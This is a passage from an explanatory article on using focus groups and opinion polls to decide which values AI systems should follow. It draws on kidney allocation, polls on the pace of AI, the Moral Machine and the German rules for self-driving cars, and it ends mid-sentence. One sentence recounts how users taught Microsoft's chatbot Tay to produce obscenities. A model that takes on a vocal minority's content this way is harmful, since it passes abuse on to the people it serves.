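# Focus groups and opinion polls as ways to find out what values a community wants its AI systems to hold

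## What it means to ask a community for its values

Focus groups and opinion polls have long been used to find out what people think. Since the 2010s, some scholars, and later some AI companies, have proposed using them to ask the people an AI system will affect which values it should follow.

The proposal addresses part of what researchers call value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. This effort becomes more pressing as people hand over decisions that nobody checks individually. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers on the subject and found broad agreement on roughly this definition, though many researchers barely defined the term or did not define it at all.

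In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, divided the problem into two questions. The technical question is how to put values into a system so that it reliably does what it should. The normative question is which values those should be, and who has the right to choose them. Gabriel doubts that engineers can build the system first and add whatever values people settle on later. Many AI systems learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That method suits moral theories which also maximise something, such as total happiness. It suits theories of rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would increase the total. So the way engineers build a system may limit which of a community's values they can put into it.

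Researchers have worked far more on the technical question than on the normative one. McKinlay and colleagues found comparatively little normative work, and most of it was conceptual, with no procedure that a developer could follow. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that technical work usually assumes one person directing one machine, and calls for attention to "social value alignment". That assumption fits language models poorly. These are programs that learn from a very large body of text to produce new text, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single company's model may serve a large part of a country. In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

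### Values, preferences and attitudes

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) defines values as the abstract motivations behind people's opinions and actions. Freedom, safety and privacy are examples. Two people may hold all three and still disagree because they rank them differently. One person's ranking can also change with the situation, so somebody who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

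A preference is more specific than a value. It ranks one option above another, such as one treatment over a different one. McKinlay and colleagues place goals between the two. In their account, people form goals by applying their values to a situation, and prefer the options that serve those goals. Much of the literature uses the three words interchangeably, which obscures the fact that a value can give grounds for criticising a preference. Gabriel points out, for example, that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, want others to fare badly, or ask for little because they have never had more.

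Much of the polling on AI measures attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable views of something, such as a politician or a technology. In September 2026, a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Gottfried and colleagues had found nearly the same majority in February, 63%, while 16% were not sure.

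The poll found that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. An engineer could not apply that result to a chatbot's behavior, because it concerns the pace of the industry and not how a chatbot should respond when someone asks for help with a letter. People who share this view also have different reasons for it. The interviews in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) include a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, a science teacher in Utah who objects that the government leaves AI companies to do as they like, and another person who worries that overuse will make people lose their personal connections.

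Only the last worry comes close to something a language model could act on. A developer might turn it into a rule that the model should encourage a lonely user to see friends. But that rule conflicts with adults' freedom to spend their evenings as they wish, and nobody asked the public which should take priority. An instruction needs a situation, the values that conflict in it, and some ranking of them, and "too fast" includes none of these.

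### The focus group and the opinion poll

Suppose a hospital wants a software tool to rank patients waiting for a kidney. Kidneys are scarce, so any ranking will make some patients wait longer. The hospital decides to ask the people it serves what the ranking should reflect.

Asking a community for its values could begin with a focus group, a discussion among a small number of chosen people, which a moderator leads and researchers record and analyse for themes and reasons. Health researchers have used the method to ask almost the same question about organ donation. The study plan *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs* provides for groups of ten to twelve people, recruited by market research companies. The researchers grouped them by age, so that people would talk among their peers, and sought a variety of cultural backgrounds and views on donation. *Public preferences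 for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* describes a session in which people first discuss transplants in general, then discuss the criteria for choosing a recipient, and finally rank the criteria that have come up. The researchers preferred discussion to a questionnaire partly because people can change their minds after talking over such a subject, and so need time to reconsider.

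A focus group produces a list of considerations, with the reasons people gave and the words they used. Its percentages can't be applied to the whole town. If eight of twelve participants put children first, the hospital has learned that the idea matters to people, but not what share of residents agree.

An opinion poll asks a sample of people a fixed set of questions to estimate what a larger population thinks. In the AP-NORC poll, 2,140 adults answered online or to an interviewer over five days. They came from a probability-based panel, a standing pool whose members the organisers selected at random instead of accepting volunteers. Labow gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, which by the usual convention means that about 95 in 100 such samples would land that close to the true figure. For a simple random sample the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),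 where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. With p = 0.5 and n = 2,140, that comes to 2.1 points. Pollsters usually state a larger figure because they weight the answers to match the population, and weighting reduces precision. The margin covers only the error from random sampling and leaves out other errors, such as those caused by a badly worded question.

The poll yields numbers with a stated error, but only for the questions the pollsters thought to ask. The hospital's pollsters could ask respondents directly how important each consideration is. They could also run a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents see pairs of imaginary patients who differ in age, waiting time and so on, and pick which patient in each pair should get the kidney. A statistician can then work out from many such choices how much weight respondents gave each characteristic.

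### Three steps from answers to a ranking

Liscio and colleagues use the term "value inference" for working out what people's values are and how they prioritise them. They divide it into three steps. Identification determines which values matter in a given context, estimation determines how each person ranks them, and aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group.

Focus groups are mainly useful for identifying which values matter to a community. The existing general lists of human values come from experts, and Liscio and colleagues consider them too generic for practical use. Kidney allocation, for example, involves specific considerations, such as whether a patient's past drinking or smoking should count, and people who discuss the subject at length are likely to raise them. Small participatory methods reach few people, but this is acceptable when the aim is to list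 all the relevant values rather than to count how many people hold each one.

Polls are used mainly for estimation. Liscio and colleagues note that surveys using a fixed list of values are the traditional way to find out how people rank them. They criticize this practice because people who answer questionnaires about their values often give incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what they do in real life. They would rather infer values from people's choices together with the reasons people give for them. Asking respondents to choose between two described patients partly addresses this criticism, since it gives them a situation to judge, though an imaginary one.

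The division of labour between focus groups and polls is rough, since focus group members often rank things and pollsters can leave a box for reasons. But it matters a great deal that the focus groups come first. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, which compared the priorities of different groups, warns that a choice experiment can reveal trade-offs only among the characteristics its designers selected, and urges wide consultation beforehand. If the hospital's focus groups never hear from anyone who cares for small children, and "has dependants" stays off the list, its weight in the tool will be zero, however many people are polled.

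Aggregation is a different matter, because neither instrument performs it. Take invented figures. Suppose that the focus groups settle on two considerations, the health a patient stands to gain and the time he or she has already waited, and that the tool scores each patient by

score = (weight of benefit × benefit) + (weight of waiting × waiting),

with both characteristics on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights that add up to 1. Patient A would benefit greatly but joined the list recently (benefit 0.9, waiting 0.3). Patient B would benefit less and has waited for years (benefit 0.4, waiting 0.9). The pollsters find that 60% of the public give benefit a weight of 0.8 and waiting 0.2, while the other 40% hold exactly the reverse.

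| Weights the hospital adopts (benefit / waiting) | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2, the majority's view | 0.78 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.2 / 0.8, the minority's view | 0.42 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.5 / 0.5, halfway between | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |

Liscio and colleagues describe two rules from the literature on combining preferences. The rule they call utilitarian picks the ranking closest to the majority, which here gives the kidney to patient A. The egalitarian rule minimizes the distance to the most dissatisfied person, which here leads to equal weights and gives the kidney to patient B. Even though both rules use the same poll, which is assumed to be flawless, the hospital still has to make a moral choice between them.

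The halfway weights are also odd because no respondent holds them. Liscio and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest working out several consensus rankings where people fall into distinct clusters. That may suit a chatbot, which can behave differently for different users, better than it suits a hospital deciding who gets a single kidney.

Breaking the work into steps also helps when somebody objects to the outcome. If a patient's daughter thinks the tool's ranking is wrong, she may have noticed a consideration that the focus groups missed, the poll results may misrepresent the views of people like her, or she may reject the way the hospital combined the answers. The hospital would need to revisit a different step in each case.

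### From reader polls to AI companies

In one modest early attempt to ask the public how a machine should behave, the Open Roboethics initiative, a group concerned with the ethics of robots, polled readers in 2014 on the "tunnel problem", a case the philosopher Jason Millar had written about. You are alone in a self-driving car on a mountain road. A child trips and falls in front of a tunnel, and the car can either drive on and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, the article that invited readers to vote, treats the question of who should decide as ethically no less important than what the car should do, so the poll covered both.

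Open Roboethics Institute's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* reports that 64% of 113 respondents would have the car drive on. When asked who should determine the car's response, 44% named the passenger, 33% lawmakers and only 12% manufacturers or designers. These figures are a poor estimate of any community's opinion, because the respondents were readers who chose to take part and 93 of them were men. The reasons they gave, which the group sorted in Open Roboethics Institute's *Results*, are more useful because they helped identify values that people hold. Among those who would drive on, 32% blamed the child for being in the road, and others felt that a car should protect the person who bought it. Some of those who chose to swerve rejected the dilemma, saying that the car ought to be able to slow down in time. The group ran further polls that year, among them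 Robohub's *Should an autonomous car be able to drive around by itself?* (2014).

Rahwan (2017) gave the idea a theory in *Society-in-the-Loop*. Engineers already used the term "human in the loop" for an operator who watches an automated system, corrects it and is accountable for its mistakes. Rahwan argued that such an operator is enough when everyone agrees on the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot, but not when software steers millions of cars or filters a nation's news. In those cases, people first have to agree on trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, and on who gains and who loses. For example, making cars safer for passengers may make them more dangerous for pedestrians. Rahwan summed up his proposal as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. Citizens tell governments what they expect through elections, opinion polls, civil society and the media, and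 he called for comparable channels between the public and the algorithms that increasingly govern them.

Besides polling, he considered reading public sentiment from social media, and he pointed to his own team's Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving car accidents. Some 2.3 million volunteers eventually judged nearly 40 million scenarios in the game, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

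In 2023, AI companies began asking the public such questions themselves. Anthropic did so in a project named Collective Constitutional AI, and OpenAI later surveyed people about how its models should behave. Their task was larger because they were asking about language models, which face many more kinds of situations than Millar's car, which had only two options. A chatbot may have to deal with kidney disease, divorce and elections, and people who have ranked their values for one of these topics have not ranked them for the others.

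## The case for asking the public, and the objection that opinion cannot settle ethics

Companies can write the rules for a chatbot without asking anyone outside, and asking takes time and money. Supporters of public input give some reasons for asking anyway that concern fairness and others that concern the quality of the resulting rules. The fairness reasons may still hold even if public opinion is a poor guide to what is right.

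### Authority to choose

One argument for asking the public is that people should have a say in choices that affect them. Developers choose between contested values when they build an AI system that many people use, and nobody elected or otherwise authorised them to choose for everyone. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the procedural justification and compares it to the American slogan "no taxation without representation".

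Newspapers and film studios make contested choices without a vote, and one could argue that AI developers may do the same because unhappy customers can leave. That argument is weaker when a system affects people who never bought it. Baum's example is a self-driving car that has to trade speed against energy use. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how programmers had set up the car. A car that learned its driving style from its passengers might go faster and pollute more, and the people outside it would have had no say.

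This argument supports giving people a say, but an opinion poll gives them little of one. The AP-NORC poll surveyed a sample of people to represent the whole United States. Unlike in an election, the rest of the country took no part, and the respondents did not agree to be bound by the result.

### Developers, models and the public

Developers who choose an AI system's rules alone will tend to choose what seems right to them. If their views differ from the public's, the rules will probably differ from what the public would choose. Anyone who thinks the public should have a say therefore has a reason to ask people directly instead of trusting developers to guess their views.

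Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared the answers of 76 AI practitioners, from universities and industry, with those of 212 members of the public. They collected the answers in 2025. Some of the largest gaps were these:

| View | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may train AI on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent | 31% | 4% |
| AI models are definitely incapable of creativity | 32% | 74% |
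| AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% |
| AI's future effect on society will be negative | 51% | 77% |
| AI brings no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |

The percentages are not good estimates for any country, because Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a site for exchanging surveys. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The direction of the gap is more believable than its size. Loakman and Lin cite a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI, which also found the experts more optimistic than the public.

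Like the polls on the pace of AI, the survey mainly measured attitudes. The copyright question comes closest to asking about a rule, but the rule is for companies, not AI systems. We also can't tell from the gap alone who is right. Practitioners know more about the technology, but Loakman and Lin note that they may also gain from rules that let them develop products faster.

A related argument is that a language model's answers carry values, whether or not anyone chose them. If those values differ from what most populations believe, the model gives many people answers based on values they don't share. On this argument, developers should find out what these people believe before deciding how the model should answer.

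In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 leading AI models a questionnaire from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. The survey's researchers place each country on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on personal freedom, which they call self-expression. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes The Economist's article at length, reports that most models came out as secular and strongly in favour of personal freedom. When The Economist used questions from a regular poll of American voters, most models leaned left and resembled Biden's 2020 voters far more than Trump's.

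Accounts of the international comparison differ on how extreme the models were. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that they were often more secular, and more supportive of civil rights and environmental causes, than the average respondent in every country. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, says this only of most countries. The weaker claim seems safer, because Il Post names only two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, that went further than Sweden in these respects. None of the 25 models reflected the values of Latin America or Africa. Even Talkie, a model trained only on texts from before 1931, was less traditional than those regions.

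Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) is compatible with this finding, although the two may seem to conflict. Before Sweden's election that year, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared the positions in the texts with those of the parties. Five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, deviated on migration, crime and gender. But Sweden itself lies near one edge of the world map of values, so a chatbot could sit in the middle of Swedish politics and still be far from average opinion in most of Africa.

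These placements call for some caution, because a model's answers can change with the language of the question. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) also cites 2025 research which found that a model's apparent match with a culture in survey tests is sometimes a product of the test's design. Still, developers do seem to have some control over the outcome. The investor Tunguz (2026) points out that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far apart in The Economist's comparison, while one of them was very close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. He concludes that training choices predict a model's position better than the laboratory it comes from.

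### Knowledge, acceptance and error

People affected by a rule often know things its designers don't. A patient who spends three days a week on dialysis can tell the hospital what another year on the waiting list would mean. Designers should ask if such knowledge would improve the rule and asking is the way to get it. Li cites a 2024 study in which researchers worked with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States to find out which rules they wanted for AI. The rules that came up in these discussions differed from the developers', and the groups' histories of oppression influenced what they asked for.

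This supports asking the affected people at some length. It gives much less support to a national poll, in which only a handful of respondents would be dialysis patients and the questionnaire might have no room for what they know. Li adds that participation burdens communities with the work of formulating and communicating their values, and that a community without the organisations to run such a process may get a worse result.

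Another argument is that developers should let people help to make an AI system's rules, because people are more willing to live with a rule they helped to make, and the system will cause less conflict if people accept its rules. The first premise is plausible for a town meeting but less so for a poll, where hardly anyone who has to live with the rule took part in making it.

A survey published in 2023 gives some idea of whether Americans even want an AI's rules to come from asking people. Its organisers ran it before the release of ChatGPT, with 1,000 paid online participants. They described three imaginary systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. For each system they offered five possible sources for its instructions:

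- the company that made it;
- the values of the people using it;
- what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think;
- what a wide range of people prefer, which the AI finds out by asking them;
- the AI's own judgment of which action would have the best outcome for society.

One version of the questionnaire asked how the AI should be designed, and another asked how far people would trust an AI designed that way. The company option was rated poorly throughout, especially on trust. The users' values were rated well except for the government adviser. The best outcome for society was rated highest across the three systems, so the people polled did not most favour the option closest to polling.

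I would be wrong to read much into that last result.

The description told respondents that the AI was extremely wise and smarter than the smartest people, which makes it easy to leave a decision to the AI. "Best outcome for society" also does not define "best". Two people who disagree about abortion could both choose it, each expecting the AI to agree with them. The organisers rewrote their description repeatedly because answers in the first four trial runs showed that people had misunderstood what kind of system it was. The clearest finding is that respondents did not want the company to decide alone.

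The last argument treats moral judgment as a kind of estimate. Individuals make mistakes, mistakes in different directions cancel out in a large group, and so the group's answer will be better than a developer's. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century when this holds. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that each person finds it with probability p, and that people err independently of one another. The majority of a group of three is then right with probability

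p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p = 0.6, this comes to 0.648 for three people and about 0.98 for 101. With p = 0.4, it falls from 0.352 for three people to about 0.02 for 101. If people are wrong slightly more often than right, a large group is almost certain to be wrong. A shared prejudice can have this effect, because people who grew up with it tend to make the same mistake, so their errors do not cancel out.

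Baum also argues that anyone who claims crowds give better answers needs a standard of what is better. That standard can't be the crowd's own opinion, since the claim would then be circular. It has to come from an ethical view chosen beforehand, but under the argument from authority, developers were not supposed to impose one.

### From what people want to what is right

Respondents to the World Values Survey say whether they agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. If most people in a country agree, a chatbot that gives the opposite answer contradicts majority opinion there, but its answer isn't necessarily wrong.

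Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, make this objection to attempts to derive an AI's values from what people think or do. The fact that most people want X does not by itself imply that X is right. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "what most people want is right", which is itself a moral claim. A second poll could not establish this premise, because the poll would carry moral weight only if the premise were already true.

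Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid, in which ethical reasoning supplies the principles and observation supplies the facts needed to apply them. Suppose a company accepts the principle that its chatbot must not deceive people. A survey is a good way to find out whether users mistake a chatbot with a human name and a photograph for a real person. The answer would help the company decide what the chatbot should do, even though no respondent had given an opinion on the ethics of deception.

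The objection is strongest against the argument that errors cancel out, and against any inference that a model is wrong because it differs from the population. It is weaker against the argument from authority, which already includes the moral premise that people should have a say in what affects them. Someone who accepts that premise can admit that the public will sometimes choose badly, as voters do in elections, and still hold that developers had no right to choose for them.

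Even so, few people would want a company to carry out whatever a majority asked for. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article in Behavioral Scientist by the team behind the Moral Machine, acknowledges that many people are biased against those who differ from them, and that racist, sexist or homophobic attitudes would be an unacceptable basis for an AI's decisions. It also acknowledges that many moral questions depend on complicated facts that most respondents haven't had time to study. But a developer who removes prejudiced answers from a poll needs a standard for recognising prejudice, and that standard has to come from outside the poll.

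### The decisions a poll leaves to its designers

Baum argues that asking the public cannot spare developers from thinking about ethics, as some may hope, because society has no single collective view to discover. Baum calls this hope the abstention justification. Before any answers come in, someone has to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

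Besides the choice between users and the general public, standing raises the question of whether to count children, future generations and animals. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and polls, like elections, usually leave children out. Parents may speak for their children, but people not yet born have no one comparable to speak for them, although a decision about pollution may affect them most. A robot that manages livestock and learns its values only from people could continue treating the animals as badly as farms do now, or worse. One might also want to exclude people with vicious views, but someone would then have to define who they are, and Baum notes that past societies defined madness very differently.

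People's values are hard to measure because each person may not have one consistent set. Baum's main example is how much people care about the future. Economists express this as a discount rate r, so that a harm t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t times as much as the same harm today. A review of 41 studies found rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm ten years away counts for nearly twice as much as one today, since 1/0.94¹⁰ is about 1.86. At an infinite rate, it counts for nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from how the rates were measured.

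The same problem can arise with one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car will speed if it learns from her driving, but it will save energy if it learns from a questionnaire about how she thinks she ought to drive. Both records are hers, and the designer has to decide which one the car should follow.

Some theorists propose that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum replies that careful thought can lead people to alarming conclusions. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned his way to the view that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Designers would also have to decide whether to imagine people thinking alone or in discussion with others.

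The kidney example showed that two aggregation rules can give the same organ to different patients. Baum adds that aggregation is also difficult when one person's view is much stronger than another's, or when people refuse any trade-off. For example, one person may believe that nobody should ever pollute beyond a certain limit, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. Software cannot balance these views if it gives both infinite weight, and it misrepresents both if it gives them finite weight. Letting people contribute as often as they like does not solve these problems. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority soon taught it to produce obscenities.

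Designers also can't leave these decisions to another poll, because they would first have to decide whom to include in it. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained when men voted to give it to them.

Baum is right that designers cannot avoid making ethical choices by asking the public, but much of the case for asking still holds. He concedes that asking can limit how much designers impose their own views. He also points out that designers who reject polls face similar decisions. If they tell an AI to maximise welfare, for instance, they must still decide whether the welfare of animals and future generations counts.

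How much power the designers keep probably depends on the case. They can publish their sampling plan and their method of combining answers before they see the results, which makes it harder to choose a method for the outcome it gives. They can also run the calculation in several defensible ways. If every version leads to the same rule, their choices made little difference. If the rule changes, as it did between the hospital's patients A and B, the designers partly made the decision themselves and should defend it as partly their own.

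### Combining opinion with principles

Several scholars accept that opinion cannot settle ethics but still want to use it. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for dealing with conflicts between values. Researchers write short cases in which the values conflict and ask the public to judge them. A machine-learning program then looks for general principles that fit the judgments. The result is a short list of rules, which people can read and criticise more easily than thousands of separate answers.

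The weakness is that a rule may accurately summarise a prejudice. Whether it does depends largely on how the researchers describe the cases. If they describe people by the harm each would suffer and leave out ethnicity, the program can't produce a rule about ethnicity. This is a sensible protection, but it comes from the researchers rather than the public.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) give public opinion a more limited role in an approach they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Reflective equilibrium is a method in moral philosophy that compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. The collective version also considers data about public attitudes, alongside competing ethical theories. Public attitudes should carry more weight in policy where reasonable people disagree than where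 there is an ethical consensus. Policymakers may therefore use some majority preferences and disregard others, provided they can give principled grounds. This answers the objection about prejudice, though somebody still has to weigh the attitudes and theories and decide which disagreements are reasonable.

Gabriel looks for fair principles rather than a single true moral theory. People with different moral beliefs could each endorse these principles for their own reasons. He doubts that philosophers will find a true theory. Even if they did, he argues, they could not convince everybody of it with evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed.

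He considers three ways of finding them. The first is to look for principles that already have support across cultures, and human rights are his main candidate. The second borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, so nobody can favour themselves. The third combines people's views through voting, discussion or some other collective procedure.

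Only the last of these requires asking people directly, although polls could help with the first by showing which principles people actually share. Gabriel's approach never claims that the principles are true, so it doesn't depend on inferring truth from popularity. It does rest on moral premises, such as that people are free and equal and that nobody should dominate anyone else, and a majority that rejected those premises would not get its way. Gabriel argues that developers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier generations accepted serious injustices without recognizing them as unjust.

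There is also the practical problem that people may agree on a principle only because it is vague. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on values such as transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what those values meant and how to apply them. A poll that asked whether AI should be fair would probably hide the same disagreement.

### The German rule on age

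In 2016 a German commission of experts in ethics, technology and law began work on the first ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its 2017 report barred software from using personal features, including age, to choose whom to protect in an unavoidable crash. According to Behavioral Scientist, Moral Machine participants largely approved of sparing children over the elderly. The commission and the participants agreed that a car should sacrifice animals to save people.

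The Moral Machine's participants were volunteers from all over the world, so the disagreement is not quite one between German experts and the German public. The researchers who ran it say that its results are no substitute for a representative sample. But if a good poll of Germans had found the same preference for the young, the commission would have had to decide whether to change its rule.

If Kim and colleagues are right, the poll alone would give the commission no reason to think the rule was wrong. Savulescu and colleagues would have the commission look for a principle that might support the preference for sparing the child. An obvious one is that a child who dies loses more years of life than an old man does. The opposing principle is that every person's life has equal worth. Both are respectable, so this looks like a reasonable disagreement in which public attitudes should count for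 something. A preference for sparing the rich would be much harder to defend in this way.

Rawls's thought experiment does not clearly favour the commission either. A rule that spares women never benefits a man, whereas everyone who is old was once young. People who did not know their age might therefore accept a rule that favoured the young, because it would protect each of them while they were young, or they might reject it because they would not want to grow old in a society that treated their lives as worth less. People could reasonably choose either way, and a discussion among citizens might help the commission see which reasons they found convincing.

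The experts had trouble agreeing on a related point. The commission's guidelines allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but forbid offsetting victims against one another. The Moral Machine team considers these rules contradictory. They may be compatible if the first refers to design choices that lower everyone's risk in advance, such as better brakes, and the second to choices between particular people in a crash. An engineer would still want to know whether the car should swerve when that would injure one person instead of five.

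The team suggest that officials could use public preferences as a tiebreaker in such cases, or to find out which policies people are likely to accept. They do not want engineers to program the majority's answers directly into cars. They add that officials who reject a public preference should expect a reaction and be ready to explain their decision. Under the German rule, for example, officials would have to explain to parents why a car may not favour a child over an eighty-year-old.

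## What polls ask and how the question shapes the answer

The Moral Machine's players had to choose between a child and an old man because the game gave them no way to say that age should make no difference. When two psychologists later added that option to a similar question, most people chose it. A commission weighing public opinion on age would therefore need to know whether respondents had that option.

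Pollsters can ask about values in several ways, such as having people rate a list of priorities or answer in their own words. Each format leaves out information a developer would need, and the same people can seem to hold quite different views depending on the format.

### Rating values one at a time

In the simplest format, pollsters name a value and ask how important it is. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave high ratings to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

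Ratings produce a rough order of priorities and show where groups differ. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition highly, and less likely to rate the environment highly. But respondents can rate all the priorities as very important without having to choose between them. If someone gives top marks to both the economy and the environment, their ratings don't show whether they think a data centre should be built if it would help the economy but harm the environment.

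A pollster can make people choose between two goals by asking which matters more. The news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos did this in a poll that ended on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important for the United States to stay ahead of the rest of the world. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey that CBS News and the polling company YouGov conducted a few days earlier, in which most Americans thought the country had to develop AI faster than China.

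The share of Americans who care about the AI race was a little under half, about a quarter or a majority, depending on the question. These answers are compatible because a person can want to beat China, think it only somewhat important, and put safety first when the two conflict. Any one of the three results alone would give a poor idea of what that person thinks.

None of them would help much with a particular decision. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a program that can act on a user's behalf, to book a flight for Friday. The agent finds a Thursday flight at half the price, and the offer ends in ten minutes. Keeping AI under human control might mean that the agent must ask before it buys anything other than a Friday flight, or only that the user can cancel afterwards. The eight in ten who rated human control highly were answering a question about the government's priorities, and they would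 probably disagree about what the agent should do.

### Three polls on the pace of AI

The same three polls, conducted within two weeks of one another, also included questions about the speed of AI development. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow it down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. The figures from the other two polls are easier to compare. The February poll by Gottfried and colleagues, also reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), used nearly the same question as AP-NORC.

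| Poll | For slower development | Other answers | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% "too fast" | 27% about right, 8% too slow | about 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 55% a slowdown would be good | 13% it would be bad | about 32% |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% "too quickly" | 19% about right, 2% too slowly | 16% not sure |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 64% and 55%. The two September polls have margins of error of 2.9 and 3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is roughly √(2.9² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The pollsters drew their respondents from different pools, which may account for some of the gap, but the questions also differ. Someone may think AI is moving too fast but doubt that a slowdown would be good, for example because China might not slow down too. AP-NORC also let respondents say they were happy with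 the current pace, while Reuters/Ipsos asked only whether slowing down would be good or bad.

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. The share who chose "too quickly" was still almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but both other answers were less common. The extra option seems to have drawn mainly people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow. However, the polls were seven months apart, and some people may have made up their minds in between. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude, and a question that doesn't offer "not sure" probably produces more of them.

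Answer options seem to have made a larger difference when pollsters asked whether AI is good or bad for society. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% saw a negative impact and 11% a positive one, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. A few weeks later, a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Almost everyone took a side in the second poll, and the positive share was nearly four times as large. Among people who took a side, the negative share was 78% in the first poll and 58% in the second.

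A plausible explanation is that many people are mildly positive about AI but say so only when the question leaves them little room to avoid it. In the ABC poll, 2% called AI extremely good for society and 17% called it extremely bad, so strong feelings were mostly negative. A question that Pew Research Center (2026) put to 3,488 adults in June fits this explanation. It offered a middle answer, and 37% said they were equally concerned and excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Answers also depend on whom the question is about. When the ABC poll asked whether AI was good or bad for respondents personally, they split 50% to 49%.

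Pollsters know about these effects and try to limit them. Pew varies the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" between respondents, so that neither option gains from always coming first. Fox News tells readers of its AI poll that question wording and order, as well as sampling error, can influence the results.

Even a perfectly worded question about pace can miss information a developer could use. The person quoted earlier who worried about losing personal connections, a 62-year-old woman in Albuquerque, also says in the Boston 25 News version of the article that the speed of AI development doesn't really bother her. A tally of answers about pace would have left out her worry.

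### From a described case to a set of weights

A vignette, such as the tunnel problem of 2014, is a short case that respondents judge. It supplies the situation that a rating leaves out, and researchers can change one detail at a time to see what difference it makes. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) described to 451 Americans a self-driving car that could save pedestrians by sacrificing its passenger, and varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. When the sacrifice would save one person, 23% approved. Approval rose with the number of lives saved, to around the 76% they had found in another survey, in which the car could save ten.

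An engineer could use this result, but only for that kind of crash. If the cases can also differ in age, speed and who broke the law, there are soon too many to ask about separately. Pairwise comparison, in which respondents choose between two options as in the hospital's choice experiment, avoids the need to ask about every case. A statistician can work out from the choices how much weight respondents give each factor, then use those weights to predict their choices for pairs that nobody has judged.

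For the hospital that wants to rank kidney patients, a common model is

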